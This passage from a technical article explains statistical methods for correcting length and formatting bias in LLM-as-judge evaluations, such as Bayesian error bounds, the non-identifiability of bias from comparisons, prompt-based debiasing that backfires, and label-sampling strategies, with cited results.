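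The bounds come from the gold labels. For each rate, Shen and colleagues start by treating every value as equally likely, update on the labelled items, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge catches 18 of 20 known failures, the method constrains its catch rate to between about 78% and 94%, a range that narrows with more labels.

The bounds reduce the variance but add some bias, because a 75% range will exclude the true rate about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent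 to having about 40% more labels, which is useful but a best case. Like the other methods, this one assumes that the labelled responses resemble the rest, so bounds from an old model's responses could exclude the right error rates for a new one.

### When a judge's bias can be separated from quality

The corrections described so far adjust an average. A more ambitious idea is to remove the bias from each response's score, for example by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for length and subtracting that term. If this worked without gold labels, it would correct individual rankings with little extra work.

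*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate its bias from the quality of the responses. Suppose response *i* has quality *θᵢ* and length *xᵢ*, and the judge adds a bonus *c* for each unit of length. Its comparisons depend only on differences in the total, *θᵢ* + *cxᵢ*. Raising every quality by *δxᵢ* and lowering the bonus by *δ* leaves each total unchanged. If a long answer beats a short one by 1.5, it might be 1.5 better, or it might be 0.5 better and gain the other 1 from its extra length. The human labellers' liking for familiar formats raised the same problem. In 48 sets of real verdicts, using 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bonus.

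Software that fits such a model still returns an answer, because it assumes in advance that length and quality are unrelated. It then treats any link between length and winning as bias. Whether this helps depends on whether the assumption is true:

| Test | Measure | Before removing length preference | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers, Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Best 5 of 30 found | 50% | 82% |
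| SummEval (news summaries) | Best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | Best 2 of 7 found | 58% | 52% |

Xu and colleagues added empty elaboration to the constructed answers at random, so length was unrelated to quality. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and removing the judge's preference for length made it somewhat worse at recognising good summaries. Nectar is weaker evidence that longer answers were better, because GPT-4 supplied its rankings and may also prefer longer answers.

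A correction for length and formatting, fitted to human labels, raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on the hardest part of LLMBar, where the comparisons are designed to fool judges with attractive but worse answers. Agreement hardly changed on the ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to the better answer.

If labels are too scarce for that, Xu and colleagues suggest using a few trusted comparisons to test whether to switch the correction on. With ten or more comparisons, the test never enabled a harmful correction, but with only 60 independent sets of responses, the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. When the correction was appropriate, the test enabled it only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% with forty.

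A developer can also measure the evaluator's length bonus without gold labels, by writing the same content at two lengths and showing the evaluator the pair in both orders. If the longer version adds nothing, any preference that holds in both orders must come from length. But the bonus for padding may differ from the bonus for the extra detail in naturally long answers.

Telling a judge to ignore a feature can also make it overlook real differences in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. In 100 test pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a necessary step of the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 100% of the time under the plain prompt but only 2% under the strictest,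 where it otherwise declared a tie. The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, but even under a milder one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time. Accuracy on pairs with a plainly wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher, so a developer who tested only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

Splitting the task into two calls worked better. The judge first rewrote each answer as a standard record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, then compared the records. The three commercial judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, but this cost more than five times as much. Some of the judging may happen in the first call, since the record lists missing support.

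### Choosing which items to label

Random sampling is the safe default, but a developer can often get a more precise estimate by labelling a larger share of the items where the judge is unreliable and weighting the results to match the full set. Suppose the judge is confident about 80% of items and disagrees with experts on 5% of them, but disagrees on 40% of the rest, and that its errors in each group go equally often in both directions. With 400 labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Taking 234 labels from the confident group and 166 from the other lowers it to 1.5, the same reduction as adding 29% more labels to the proportional sample.

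*Large Language Model Hacking (2025)* describes two more aggressive strategies. One labels only the items with the lowest confidence, and the other chooses items using a model trained to predict the judge's errors. Both are good for finding mistakes to study or train on. But if some items have no chance of being chosen, no weighting can recover the average over all items. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data (2026)* avoids this by giving every comparison a minimum probability of being chosen when it works out how best to use a labelling budget.

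The best choice also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *Metric Match*, by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge's scores correlate with those of several other models on each. Experts then label the subset whose correlations are closest to those on the full dataset. Compared with labelling a single random subset, this lowered the average error by 18.7% and reduced the labels needed by 32.5%. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The method also relies on other models differing from the judge in similar ways to people, so it will probably help less where all the models make the same mistakes.

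*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges (2026)* warns that choosing the most informative comparisons for training a reward model can bring out bias that an earlier correction missed. A comparison may look informative about quality when it mostly reflects the judge's preferences. Accounting for this when choosing comparisons reduced the resulting policy's shortfall by 29.1% on Chatbot Arena data, compared with a similar method that did not.

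### When to label again

If only the judge or its prompt changes, the existing gold labels are still valid. The developer can run the new judge on the labelled responses and recalculate the correction, as long as nobody used those labels to choose the new prompt.

The old correction may fail when the model under test changes, even if the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation (2025)* recommends labelling some of each new policy's responses and checking whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the developer should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute levels. But with 100 fresh labels and differences that vary as much as in the PPI example, the standard error is 4 points, so the check would usually miss an error of 5 points. Including the fresh labels in a new PPI estimate is safer than treating a passed check as proof that the old correction still holds.

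The same applies after best-of-N selection or further training. The new random sample then has to come from the selected responses or the retrained policy's responses.
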